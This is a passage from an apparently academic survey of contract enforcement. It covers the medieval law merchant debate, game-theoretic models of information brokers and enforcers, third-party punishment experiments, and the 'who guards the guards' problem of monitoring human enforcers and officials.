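Historians have also rejected the broader story that medieval merchants everywhere shared one body of commercial law, which they had created themselves. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of it. In English sources, "law merchant" almost always referred to special court procedures for merchants. The legal scholar Ralf Michaels, whom Dyble cites, thinks that defenders of the story care little about what happened and use the Middle Ages as a thought experiment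 about law without a state.

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, come closest to defending the model. They too found surprisingly little documentary evidence that fear of ostracism made merchants obey the courts. But they point out that if the threat worked, there would have been few boycotts to record. As with the Maghribi traders, the lack of recorded boycotts doesn't show whether the threat worked. They also think that merchant courts, whose jurisdiction was limited, must have relied on reputation more than royal courts did.

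Their own model makes it harder to assume that strong courts and strong boycotts existed side by side. Suppose Bruno has cheated someone, but Carla knows a court will make him honour his next contract. She can then safely trade with him, so his bad record does him less harm. Effective courts therefore weaken a community's power to punish. If the courts at Champagne were as effective as Edwards and Ogilvie believe, merchants there had less reason to shun a known cheat.

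The two models also give different reasons why state courts eventually took over. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a state that can seize a debtor's property saves everyone the cost of checking records, and that the saving grows with the volume of trade. Masten and Prüfer doubt that states were ever too weak to enforce contracts. English royal courts in the twelfth century could have enforced them but chose not to. Masten and Prüfer suggest that better ships made trade between distant strangers more valuable, and that courts suit such trade better because distant merchants hear less about each other.

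The mathematical result does not depend on the history. If the costs satisfy the condition, merchants who never meet twice can trade honestly under a judge who has no power over their goods. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, acknowledges the historical doubts but still values the result because it shows how little traders need to know. The judge reports only whether a trader has left a judgment unpaid, whereas a public ledger such as Bitcoin's stores every transaction. Almendares also likes that a cheat can clear his name by paying, and suggests that a similar institution might help where lawsuits cost more than the sums in dispute.

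The fairs can no longer support the claim that merchants managed long-distance trade without public courts. Many economists had drawn that claim from the article, including as a lesson for poor countries with weak legal systems. Anyone who recommends private judges based on the model needs an actual case in which traders checked the records, shunned those who had not paid, and had no police to rely on.

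## Third parties who punish

The Law Merchant kept records and left punishment to the traders. An enforcer, such as a bailiff who seizes a debtor's goods or a gangster who breaks a debtor's windows, punishes cheats himself. He can deter people who don't care about their reputation, but he can also demand much more for his services than a record-keeper can.

### Information and enforcement as businesses

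A Sicilian cattle breeder explained to the sociologist Diego Gambetta why he needed a go-between. The butcher knew the breeder wanted to sell him a bad animal, and the breeder knew the butcher wanted to avoid paying. So both paid a man called Peppe a percentage of the deal. Peppe took 2% when he mainly supplied information, and more when he also guaranteed the animal and the payment.

*On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) treats these services as two businesses, called Info and Enfo. Its traders rarely meet the same partner twice, know little about each other and have no court to turn to. *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007) gives a simpler version that fits the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without a third party, everyone cheats and earns 1 a round. A trader can also stay at home and earn 0.

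Info charges each customer a fee F every round and tells him whether his partner has ever cheated a customer. Customers are honest with each other, but they cheat anyone who has a bad record or has not paid Info. An honest customer therefore earns 2 − F a round. If he cheats, he gains 1 point now but earns only 1 in every later round, a loss of 1 − F each time. Let r be the interest rate that matches the traders' impatience, so that 1 point in every later round is worth 1 ÷ r points now. A δ of 0.8 corresponds to an r of 0.25. He stays honest if (1 − F) ÷ r is at least 1, so the fee can be at most 1 − r.

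Info may also be tempted to sell someone permission to cheat a customer. The buyer would pay up to 1 point, but Info would lose the victim's fee F in every later round, a loss with a present value of F ÷ r. He therefore refuses if F is at least r. Both limits on the fee can hold only if r is at most 1/2, so δ must be at least 2/3.

Info keeps no record of cheating against people who have not paid him. If he did, their partners would be honest for fear of a bad record, and nobody would need to pay. The Law Merchant solved a similar problem by hearing appeals only from traders who had made a query.

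Enfo severely punishes anyone who cheats one of his customers, but he supplies no information. Suppose everyone in a town is a customer except Bruno. Enfo would punish Bruno for cheating any of them, but would not protect him from being cheated. Bruno would earn 0 whether he traded or stayed at home, so he would pay a fee of up to 2 to join and trade honestly. Peppe may have charged more for a guarantee because a trader without Enfo's protection is worse off than one without Info's reports. This could explain the higher price even if the two services cost him the same to provide.

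The table compares what traders keep when δ is 0.8 and the third party charges the highest fee he can.

| Third party | Fee | Trader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 1 |
| **Info** | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| **Enfo, who punishes anyone who cheats a customer** | 2 | 0 |
| **Enfo, who can punish only his own customers** | 1 | 1 |

Although all the traders are honest, they are worse off with the more powerful Enfo than with no enforcer. Each would like the town to be rid of him, but none gains by being the only one to leave. Dixit points out that such an enforcer can take more from the traders than he adds.

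An Enfo who can punish only his own customers has to charge less, because a trader who does not join can still cheat, and earns 1 when his partner cheats back. Traders pay to become liable to punishment because other customers are honest only with people whom Enfo can punish, so joining makes a trader's promise credible. Dixit quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who listed the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of companies, because nobody would do business with a company that could not be held to its word.

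Enforcement also costs more to set up, since an enforcer must first convince people that he is dangerous. Dixit therefore expects enforcers to handle large deals and leave small ones to people who only sell information.

### Choosing to be punishable

Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer (2020), in *Can intermediaries assure contracts?*, tested both businesses in the laboratory. They recruited 240 people at the universities of York and Hannover and put them into groups of eight for 50 rounds. Each round, the computer randomly paired the members of each group, and the two in each pair decided separately whether to play. If both accepted, they played a prisoner's dilemma for tokens worth a penny each in York and two eurocents each in Hannover; otherwise both got nothing.

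| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 10, 10 | −10, 20 |
| **Cheats** | 20, −10 | −1, −1 |

Six groups played this game without a third party. In the others, subjects could register with a third party at the start of each round, and each subject saw whether his partner had registered. Twelve groups had an enforcer, who fined registered subjects for cheating. The fine was 10 tokens in half of these groups and 20 in the rest. Another twelve had a record-keeper, who showed a registered subject's partner how often that subject had cheated in the last five rounds for which he had registered. Registering with the record-keeper was free in half of these groups and cost half a token in the rest.

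Selfish subjects who reasoned correctly would refuse to play when there was no third party or when there were only records, because they knew which round was last and would have no reputation to protect in it. With fines, they would register, play with others who had registered, and be honest. A registered subject who cheats an honest partner gets 20 − 10 = 10 under the lower fine, no more than by being honest, and 0 under the higher fine.

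| Third party | Subjects who registered | Pairs who played | Honest moves when they played | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 58% | 16% | 0.6 |
| **Record-keeper, free** | 60% | 58% | 31% | 1.7 |
| **Record-keeper, half a token** | 41% | 47% | 34% | 1.2 |
| **Enforcer, fine of 10** | 67% | 61% | 61% | 2.4 |
| **Enforcer, fine of 20** | 68% | 69% | 80% | 5.2 |

Fines worked much better than records, and the gap widened over time. With the fine of 20, the rate of honest play rose by about 0.8 percentage points a round. It fell by about 0.6 points a round without a third party and by 0.35 with free records. Even with the higher fine, the groups earned well under the 10 tokens a round they could have earned, mainly because subjects did not register about a third of the time.

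The payoffs help to explain why records had so little effect. Someone who accepted a game and cheated lost only 1 token if his partner also cheated, and won 20 if the partner was honest. This gamble was profitable on average if more than one partner in 21 was honest, and without a third party about one in six was. Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer think that a few such gamblers undermined trust in the record-keeper, and that a larger loss from mutual cheating might have kept them out. A subject with a bad record could also hide it for a round by not registering, or clear it by behaving well for five registered rounds.

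Honest play also varied widely among groups with the same rules, from 8% to 66% where registering with the record-keeper cost half a token. With only six groups for each version, the averages are too uncertain to rank the two kinds of record-keeper.

A computer program enforced the rules in this experiment. It had a record of every move, could not be bribed and deducted fines automatically. Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer acknowledge that a real enforcer would probably have to collect a deposit in advance, which might put customers off. They mention France and Germany, which broke the European Union's budget rules and successfully refused to pay the fines.

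### When the community should leave it to the enforcer

A community can punish a cheat by withdrawing its cooperation, and an enforcer can punish him directly. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that adding the community's punishment to the enforcer's can reduce the total deterrence, even if each would deter people on its own.

Their simplest model has a group of producers and one enforcer. In every round, each producer decides how much effort to contribute, which benefits everyone else in the group, including the enforcer. The enforcer can then spend effort on punishing any producer who contributed too little. Everyone sees what everyone else does. Punishing brings the enforcer no direct gain, but if he ever lets an offender off, the producers stop cooperating for good. He is therefore willing to spend up to what the group's future cooperation is worth to him.

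Suppose the producers' future effort is worth 10 points to an enforcer, and each point he spends on punishing takes 3 from the offender. He will spend up to 10, so the offender can lose 30. If the producers also hold back their effort for a round, the offender loses another 2 points. But the enforcer benefits from their effort as much as the offender does, so he loses 2 points as well and will now spend only 8 on punishing. The most the offender can lose falls from 30 to 3 × 8 + 2 = 26. With a weak enforcer, who takes only half a point from the offender for each point he spends, holding back effort instead raises the offender's maximum loss from 0.5 × 10 = 5 to 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6.

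Let g(y) be the offender's loss when the enforcer spends y. If players withdraw enough cooperation to cost the offender 1 point, the enforcer spends 1 point less, which spares the offender g′(y), the harm the last point would have done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if g′(y) is at least 1 for every y, no arrangement sustains more cooperation than leaving punishment to the enforcer. Under that arrangement, he punishes the offender once, as hard as he is willing to, and everyone cooperates as before in the next round.

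If g′(y) is too low, the producers should do some of the punishing. The offender "repents" by contributing his usual effort for a round while the others contribute less or nothing. If the group can shut out one person without hurting the rest, it does better to ostracise him. If the enforcer's punishments hardly hurt, the group can do almost as well by threatening that everyone will stop cooperating.

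The enforcer should punish each offence only once. An offender who faces several rounds of punishment for the same offence has less reason to start working again, and he can keep shirking while those punishments continue. If a single harsh punishment is followed by a return to normal, each new offence brings him a large loss.

A group that appoints an enforcer also loses a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a group with k producers is better off without an enforcer if the first point he gives up to punish an offender takes no more than (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δk) points from the offender. With ten producers and a δ of 0.9, this limit is 0.01, so the result rules out only very ineffective enforcers. An enforcer raises cooperation if the players are patient enough, the group is large enough or his punishments are effective enough.

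Cooperation is also less fragile with enforcers than with contagion, because with enforcers it breaks down only if somebody makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to punish it.

Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, take a more favourable view of combining the two kinds of enforcement. In their model, people trade some things on a market, where a government punishes cheats, and exchange others informally with neighbours. When the government convicts someone of cheating on the market, it publishes his name, and his neighbours can stop dealing with him. For example, if a cheat gains 1 point, the government catches one cheat in five, and the fine is 4 points, the average penalty is 0.8, which is less than he gains. If a conviction also loses him neighbours' favours worth 2 points, the average penalty rises to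 1.2, which is more than he gains.

The two papers disagree mainly because their boycotts hurt different people. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, producers who withhold effort also remove the enforcer's reason to punish. In Jackson and Xing's model, neighbours exclude only the convict, and the government's ability to punish does not depend on the favours neighbours exchange. This arrangement does depend on honest courts. If officials often convict innocent people, a conviction is weak evidence of bad character, and even honest people expect to lose their neighbours' trust someday. Once there is so much corruption that neighbours ignore convictions, enforcement suddenly becomes much weaker.

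### A third person whom both players will meet again

A third person can sometimes deter cheating without holding an official position, being paid or knowing that anyone cheated. In Shichijo's (2012) *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game*, two players, here called Ana and Bruno, play a prisoner's dilemma with each other only once. From the second round on, one of them, chosen at random each time, plays the same game with a third player, Marta. The payoffs in every game are T = 100, R = 75, P = 45 and S = 10, and δ is 3/4. Each player sees only the games he or she plays.

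If Bruno cheats Ana, she can't punish him, but she can defect against Marta. Marta may then conclude that something went wrong between the other two and defect against both. Bruno then loses Marta's cooperation even though she never saw him cheat. This is a three-person version of the contagion that Kandori described.

With these payoffs, plain contagion narrowly fails. If Bruno is always honest, he gets 75 in the first game and expects 112.5 from his later games with Marta, a total of 187.5. If he always defects, he gets 100 from Ana. He then has a one-in-two chance of taking another 100 by meeting Marta in the second round, before Ana can. Adding his later payoffs of 45 brings his expected total to about 188.1. He would stay honest only if δ were at least 0.753.

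Shichijo closes this small gap by allowing one unpunished defection. If Marta plays with Ana in the second round and with Bruno in the third, Bruno may defect against Marta once while she cooperates. This raises the expected value of honesty to about 191. If Bruno cheated Ana in the first game, he does not get this privilege, because Ana would defect against Marta in the second round and so alert her. Marta accepts 10 points in the third round because she expects 225 from the cooperation that follows, whereas defecting would bring her at most 225 in total.

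Shichijo's proof covers only this one set of numbers, but plain contagion also works with other payoffs if the players are patient enough. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, Bruno's comparison requires a δ of about 0.78, while 1/2 is enough when two players meet every round. The harder requirement is that Marta blame an unexplained defection on the game she did not see. If she thinks Ana is merely in a bad mood, Bruno escapes punishment.

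### Bystanders who pay to punish

All these third parties have something to gain. Enfo collects fees, the enforcer in a group of producers wants their cooperation to continue, and Marta protects herself. In experiments published in 2004, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether students in Zurich would also punish when they had nothing to gain.

In the first, 66 students played once in anonymous groups of three. One member, the giver, had 100 points and could pass up to 50 of them to a second, who had none. The third, a bystander, had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the giver's payoff by 3 points for each point spent. The instructions used the term "deduction points" and did not mention punishment. Bystanders chose in advance how many points to spend for each possible gift, and the computer applied the choice that matched the actual gift.

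For every gift below 50, about 60% of the bystanders spent their own points to reduce the giver's payoff, though a selfish bystander would have kept the points. They spent more the less he gave. When he gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which reduced his payoff by 42. That still left him with 58, slightly more than the 50 he would have kept in an equal split.

In the second experiment, 72 students formed groups of two players and a bystander. Each player could keep 10 points (defect) or transfer them to the other player (cooperate), and Fehr and Fischbacher tripled any points transferred. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 40 and the cooperator 0. Each player also received a fixed 15 points. When one player defected on a cooperator, 46% of the bystanders paid to punish the defector. When both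 defected, 21% paid to punish. Bystanders rarely punished cooperators. The table shows a player's payoff before and after the average punishment, excluding the fixed 15 points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, before punishment** | 30 | 0 |
| **Cooperate, after punishment** | 29.8 | −0.2 |
| **Defect, before punishment** | 40 | 10 |
| **Defect, after punishment** | 29.9 | 8.3 |

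The bystanders' punishment cancelled almost all the gain from defecting on a cooperator. They did little to punish a player who defected on a defector, perhaps because they thought he was only protecting himself. A player who was sure his partner would cooperate would therefore have had hardly any selfish reason to defect, but one who doubted it would still have had a reason.

Victims punished more severely than bystanders. In a further experiment with 92 subjects, a giver lost about 13.6 points for every 10 by which his gift fell short of an equal split when the recipient could punish him, and about 6.2 when only an outsider could. Giving less than half therefore reduced the giver's earnings when the recipient could punish, but still increased them when only an outsider could.

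Students in Zurich may not be typical. In 2006 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that some people in each of 15 populations, including farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers, would pay to punish unequal offers. How much they punished varied widely, and populations that punished more also shared more when nobody could punish them. Henrich and colleagues later found more punishment in larger communities, perhaps because people in small ones can rely on knowing each other's reputations.

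### Would they do it outside the laboratory?

Subjects in these experiments had little to do except decide how much to deduct, and they may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to deduct something. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. Asking for decisions in advance could also distort the results, because people may misjudge how angry they would be.

In 2013 Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough tried to remove both problems. In their experiment victims of unfairness still punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses envied the unfair player's gains rather than feeling angry on the victim's behalf. In 2018 Pedersen and McCullough, with William McAuliffe, reported five more experiments in which subjects were insulted by a stranger or saw a stranger insult someone else. Subjects punished strangers who insulted them and, to a lesser degree, those who insulted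 a friend, but they did not reliably punish those who insulted another stranger.

These experiments seriously challenge the idea that people commonly punish on behalf of strangers, though an insult is a different offence from breaking an agreement. They also don't explain why bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's second experiment punished so selectively. A subject who only wanted to please the researchers would have to guess that he should punish a defector five or six times as hard if the defector's partner had cooperated than if both had defected, though he could have guessed this if he shared the norm.

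Another possibility is that people punish to look good. Kurzban, with Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien, found in 2007 that people punished more when others would know about it, even if the only others were the experimenters. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people trusted those who had punished a selfish player more than those who had not, and that the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. A bystander who will deal with the onlookers later may therefore recover what he spends on punishing.

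*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) notes that researchers have long debated whether third parties punish out of self-interest or moral commitment, and its title points to moral commitment. Young children are useful subjects for this question because they probably think less than adults do about how their choices will affect their reputation. In experiments, six-year-olds have given up something of their own to stop an unfair division between two other children.

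Evidence from ordinary life is scarce. The philosopher Francesco Guala reviewed it in 2012 and found few cases in which members of small societies without a state punished wrongdoers at a substantial cost to themselves. They mostly gossiped about, mocked or avoided the offender, or punished him together, which spread the cost. In a field experiment in the Athens underground, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had people break everyday rules, such as the one against littering, in front of strangers, most of whom said nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher had already noted that such evidence is hard to use, because an observer in the field can rarely tell whether someone punishes out of principle or for the sake of a reputation.

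Shen, Cai and Wu (2025), in *The Effect of Third-Party Interventions on Prosocial Behavior*, combined 130 results from 40 studies with 10,289 participants. They found that people behaved considerably better when third parties could intervene, whether by punishing, rewarding or compensating victims. The published version, *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (2025), adds that the effect was larger when intervention was more likely and when it was stronger. If bystanders outside the laboratory seldom intervene, the effect there should be much smaller.

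Telling others about a cheat costs much less than fining him, and most of Kamei and Nesterov's subjects did so when it was free. A community that depends on unpaid bystanders can therefore expect plenty of information about cheats but few people willing to confront them.

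## Who checks the enforcer

A community with too few volunteers to confront cheats can hire an enforcer, but then it depends on him to do his job. The Roman satirist Juvenal, mocking husbands who set guards on their wives, asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from that question and contrasted Juvenal with Plato, who has a speaker in *The Republic* call it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

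### The regress

Suppose the bailiff's job is to seize 2 points from any player who defects and refuses to pay the fine. Each seizure takes him half a point of effort, and his salary is the same whatever he does. A selfish bailiff does not seize the points. He does even better by threatening to seize them, since the player would give him up to 2 points not to. A supervisor could punish him for this, but supervising also takes effort, and the bailiff can offer the supervisor a share of his bribes.

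The general argument has five steps:

1. People break a rule whenever they gain by it and nobody would punish them.
2. Enforcers gain by neglecting their job, because punishing costs effort and taking bribes pays.
3. So an enforcer does his job only if someone else would punish him for neglecting it.
4. That person must be a further enforcer, who needs an enforcer of his own.
5. The number of people is finite, so one enforcer has nobody above him.

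The last enforcer has no one above him to check his work, so he neglects his job. The enforcer below him then has nothing to fear and neglects his, and so on down to the bailiff. Cooperation unravels in the same way when players know which round is last.

Harwick (2020), in *Inside and Outside Perspectives on Institutions*, describes the regress as second-order free riding repeated endlessly, because people would rather let others punish cheaters, and would also rather let others punish those who fail to punish. Harwick adds that a small group can appeal to an outside authority, but a whole society can't, because any authority it has consists of its own members.

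Hurwicz observed that many societies enforce their rules fairly well, so at least one step in the argument must often be false. The proposed solutions differ in which step they reject.

### Guards who want to do the job

A device can sometimes punish rule-breakers. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The spikes can't be bribed, but somebody has to install and maintain them.

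Hurwicz's main answer is that some people's ethical standards rule out corruption even when they would profit from it. He calls them *intervenors* if they also have the power, money or standing to restrain the guards below them. He thought that they were rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. One intervenor at the top of a chain is enough to stop the regress, provided that he can see what the guards below him do. In the dice experiments in Zurich, about 39% of students seem to have reported honestly with no risk of exposure, which suggests that people with such standards are not very rare. However, those students had only a few francs at stake, and a judge may be offered much more.

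Harwick goes further, arguing that large societies need people whose preferences differ from their material payoffs. One of his examples is the medieval trial by ordeal, in which a suspect put his hand into boiling water and God was supposed to protect the innocent. According to the economist Peter Leeson, innocent people agreed to the ordeal and guilty people refused, so the priests could tell them apart and adjust the severity. This worked only as long as suspects believed in the ordeal.

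Voters can help keep enforcers honest even if no one is unusually virtuous. Suppose the police and their elected supervisors are both corrupt. Citizens suffer from bad policing and can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a selfish reason to keep the police honest. Citizens need no guard above them because they want the law enforced. But one vote rarely decides an election, so a selfish citizen has little reason to study how the police behave and may leave that to others.

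Ambition can have the same effect as elections. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame. But officials who benefit from exposing corruption may also benefit from fabricating cases.

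### Guards who watch each other

Hurwicz also imagines three guards who check on one another in a circle. The first protects the treasure and checks on the third, the second checks on the first, and the third checks on the second. Every guard is watched, so no fourth is needed. Hurwicz claims that this works only on the assumption that watching someone makes him behave honestly.

That assumption is doubtful. Suppose guard 1 steals some of the treasure. Guard 2 should report him for fear of guard 3, and guard 3 should report guard 2's silence for fear of guard 1. But guard 1 is the thief, and he is unlikely to report guard 3 for helping to cover up his own theft. He can also share the loot with the other two.

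Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, makes this objection to the circle and then asks whether an endless supply of fresh monitors would do better. In his model, one monitor investigates a suspect and may accuse him. A second monitor investigates whether the accusation was made up and may accuse the first, a third investigates the second, and so on. Investigations cost money and sometimes fail. A monitor who finds evidence of wrongdoing can also sell his silence to the culprit. Honest monitoring then needs two things at every level:

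- **The reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the culprit's fine.** If the fine is 2 and the reward is 1, a bribe of 1.5 leaves both better off.
- **The fine for a made-up accusation must be larger than the reward for an accusation.** Some false accusers escape. If half of them do, the fine must be at least twice the reward.

If the first monitor's reward is 1, his fine must be at least 2. The second monitor's reward must then be at least 2 and his fine at least 4, and the eleventh monitor's reward must be at least 1,024. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly, even if the chain never ends. The proof assumes that neighbouring monitors can always strike a deal, and he notes that having two monitors at each level might make such deals harder.

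### The community as the last guard

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the threat that traders will stay away keeps the judge from extorting money. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a harsher threat, in which all the producers stop contributing for good if their enforcer ever fails to punish an offender.

Suppose each of ten producers spends 1 point of effort a round, which gives every other member of the group, including the enforcer, 0.3 points. The enforcer then gets 3 points a round. With a δ of 0.8, his future rounds are worth 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 12 points in total. If he has to give up 1 point to take 1 point from a shirker, he will do it, because he would lose 12 by sparing the shirker.

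In general, let x be the effort of each producer, f(x) its value to every other member, k the number of producers and g(y) the harm the enforcer does by spending y. The most that this arrangement can sustain satisfies two equations:

x = g(y)

y = δ ÷ (1 − δ) × k × f(x)

Under the first condition, a producer loses as much from punishment as he saves by shirking. Under the second, the enforcer spends as much on punishing as he would lose if cooperation ended.

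Nobody has to make the producers carry out their threat. Once each producer expects the others to contribute nothing, contributing would only waste effort. The regress stops because no individual loses anything by carrying out the final punishment.

The producers lose a lot as a group when cooperation ends. In the example, each gets 2.7 from the other nine and spends 1, so he loses 1.7 a round. They would all gain by giving a negligent enforcer another chance, and an enforcer who expects one has little to fear.

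They must also find out what he did. Everyone in this version of the model sees everything, but suppose the producers discover a secret deal only some of the time. The shirker would offer up to 1 point to escape punishment, and the enforcer would save the 1 point he loses by punishing, so he gains up to 2 by taking the bribe. A gain of 2 outweighs the risk of losing 12 if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a hierarchy in which senior enforcers control junior ones and the community disciplines only those at the top. The community then has fewer people to watch, but it has to judge them by what happens several levels below.

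### Testing the monitor

A restaurant owner hires a man to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only he will know the answer. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he will report that. With a fixed wage he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, published 2012), Rahman proposes that she sometimes secretly take money from the till and pay him only when his report fits what she did.

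The same idea works for a monitor who checks on a worker. Suppose the worker loses 1 point by working and the monitor loses 1 point by checking. The owner secretly tells the worker to work on 90% of days and shirk on the other 10%. Independently, she tells the monitor to check on 20% of days. She pays them as follows on the days she tells the monitor to check, and nothing on other days.

| Secret instruction to the worker | Monitor reports "worked" | Monitor reports "shirked" |
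|---|---|---|
| **Work (90%)** | Monitor 1.11, worker 5 | Nothing |
| **Shirk (10%)** | Nothing | Monitor 10, worker 0 |

A monitor who checks always gives the right report. He earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. If he skips the check, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 by always reporting "worked" and 0.1 × 10 = 1 by always reporting "shirked". So he loses nothing by checking, and slightly higher payments would make checking strictly better. A worker told to work expects 0.2 × 5 = 1 for doing so, which just covers his effort, and he gets nothing if he shirks and the monitor catches him.

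The owner can't have the worker work every day, because the monitor could then report correctly without looking. She can have the worker work 99% of days, but the payment for correctly reporting shirking then rises to 100. Rahman notes that the owner could avoid the lost work by secretly telling the worker to do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing socks.

Similar tests are common. American airport security staff see fake images of bombs on their screens, and police investigators in New York dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in. In Rahman's scheme, the owner can check a monitor without having another monitor repeat his work, because she set the test and already knows the answer.

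The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what his instructions are. The monitor can then report correctly without checking, the worker can collect his pay without working, and each saves a point. Rahman acknowledges this, but replies that not sharing the information is still an equilibrium. That gives little reassurance to an owner whose two employees can easily talk to each other.

The owner must also keep her word. Rahman assumes that she commits to the payments and that her instructions are verifiable. If she could lie about her instructions, she could avoid paying anyone. The monitor can't take over her role, because he would have to pay the worker himself and so would never confirm that the work was done. The scheme therefore moves the need for trust from the monitor to the person who tests him. This helps when a single owner profits from accurate reports, but it helps less in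 a police force whose chief shares in the bribes.

### When the evidence runs out

Voters and producers can discipline an enforcer only if they know what he did, and they usually learn it from journalists, auditors or courts. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) asks whether rewards and punishments alone can make these intermediaries tell the truth.

His main example is a doping test. The authorities take two blood samples from an athlete, and if the first tests positive, a second laboratory tests the other. This uses up the blood, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory's report. If clearing or condemning the athlete benefits that laboratory, it will do so. If it gains nothing either way, it will skip the test to save the cost. Its report therefore does not depend on the blood. The first laboratory knows that others will compare its report only with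 this one, so no system of rewards can make an honest test worthwhile for it.

More samples don't help. Even with a thousand, the last laboratory's report is worthless, so the one before it has no incentive to test, and so on back to the first. As a result, no laboratory uses any samples.

Strulovici proves that society learns nothing at all if four conditions hold together:

- The intermediaries don't care about the truth for its own sake.
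- Evidence runs out as people gather it, or for other reasons.
- The truth never comes out by itself.
- The intermediaries report one after another.

Science meets the second condition more easily than criminal investigation does. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, and physicists can weigh the electron as often as they like, so it is possible to reward people whose reports later findings confirm and punish the rest. Investigators of a crime usually don't know how much evidence exists. Suitable rewards can still work if, after each find, the chance that more evidence remains stays above some fixed level, but not if there is a known limit to the evidence, however high.

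The burning of the German parliament in February 1933, which the Nazis used to suspend civil liberties, shows how evidence disappears. In 1934 the Nazis beheaded Marinus van der Lubbe for the fire, and most of the Nazi stormtroopers whom later historians suspected of involvement died in a purge. Fritz Tobias, the leading post-war expert, argued that van der Lubbe had acted alone, but Tobias's own files contained a stormtrooper's sworn statement to the contrary. The statement became public only in 2019.

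The enforcers would still need checking if the authorities had laboratories report at the same time and rewarded them when their findings matched. Two laboratories that always report "clean" will also match, and the official who collects the findings can tell each what to say, so he needs checking too.

A few ethical people make a large difference, even if nobody knows who they are. Suppose half of all athletes are guilty, a test costs 1 and is always right, and the second laboratory is honest with probability p. The first laboratory gets a reward W if the two reports match. Testing instead of guessing raises its chance of matching an honest laboratory from 1/2 to 1. It doesn't change the chance of matching a dishonest one, whose report doesn't depend on the blood. The test is therefore worthwhile if p × W ÷ 2 is at least 1, which means W must be at least 5 if p is 0.4 and at least 200 if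 p is 0.01.

Only the first laboratory's belief about p enters this calculation. If everybody wrongly thinks the second laboratory is corrupt, nobody can use its honest report to discipline anyone, while a corrupt second laboratory that everybody thinks is honest may still lead the first to test honestly. Strulovici concludes that scandals which destroy trust in institutions can do damage far beyond the offence.

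His theorem does not fully answer the question in his title. He treats the result as a reference point, and it does not cover societies where evidence is reproducible or the truth eventually comes out. For crimes with few witnesses and for corruption among officials, though, it is a serious objection to Hurwicz's hope that self-interest alone might be enough.

### What officials expect of each other

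The economist Kaushik Basu thinks that most accounts of law overlook the regress because they treat the police as robots that automatically enforce the law. He argues that anything a policeman could do to a speeding driver after a speeding law passed, he could have done before. Once theorists count the police, judges and politicians as players, a new law can't change anyone's payoffs, only what people expect each other to do.

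Basu's example adds an officer to the prisoner's dilemma. With the running payoffs and a fine of 2, it looks like this.

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer ignores offences** | Players 2 each, officer 0 | Cooperator 0, defector 3, officer 2 | Players 1 each, officer 2 |
| **Officer enforces the law** | Players 2 each, officer 1 | Cooperator 0, defector 1, officer 1 | Players −1 each, officer 1 |

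If all three choose at once, there are two equilibria: either both players defect and the officer ignores it, or both cooperate and the officer enforces the law. A law that requires cooperation makes the second equilibrium a *focal point*, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. A law that calls for something other than an equilibrium will fail, because someone will do better by disregarding it.

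The game has a weakness because the officer prefers to enforce the rules only when there is nobody to punish. If he acts after seeing what the players did, he ignores any defection, since his payoff is 2 for ignoring it and 1 for punishing it. The players know this and defect.

Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book *The Republic of Beliefs*, raises the main objection, that something must make the officer enforce the law. Basu answers that a superior may punish him if he doesn't. But then the model should include a penalty for neglect, and it is hard to see where that penalty would come from without the law. No superior would discipline an officer for ignoring a driver whose speed is legal. Odorović concludes that the law does change the officer's payoffs.

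Basu can reply that the superior could always discipline the officer, and that the law only leads everyone to expect it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to count the superior as a player in the game. If he is not a player, the law changes the officer's payoffs, and if he is, the law changes what people expect him to do. Either way, the officer enforces the law because he expects the superior to act, and the superior acts because he expects others to hold him to it.

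Officials who expect this of each other don't need a final enforcer to watch the rest. But the same reasoning applies to officials who all expect each other to take bribes. An honest one has nobody to report to and may lose his job for trying. Basu's theory explains how both kinds of government can last. It explains little about how a country moves from one to the other, beyond suggesting that a new law takes time to displace old expectations.

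### Enforcers who can take bribes

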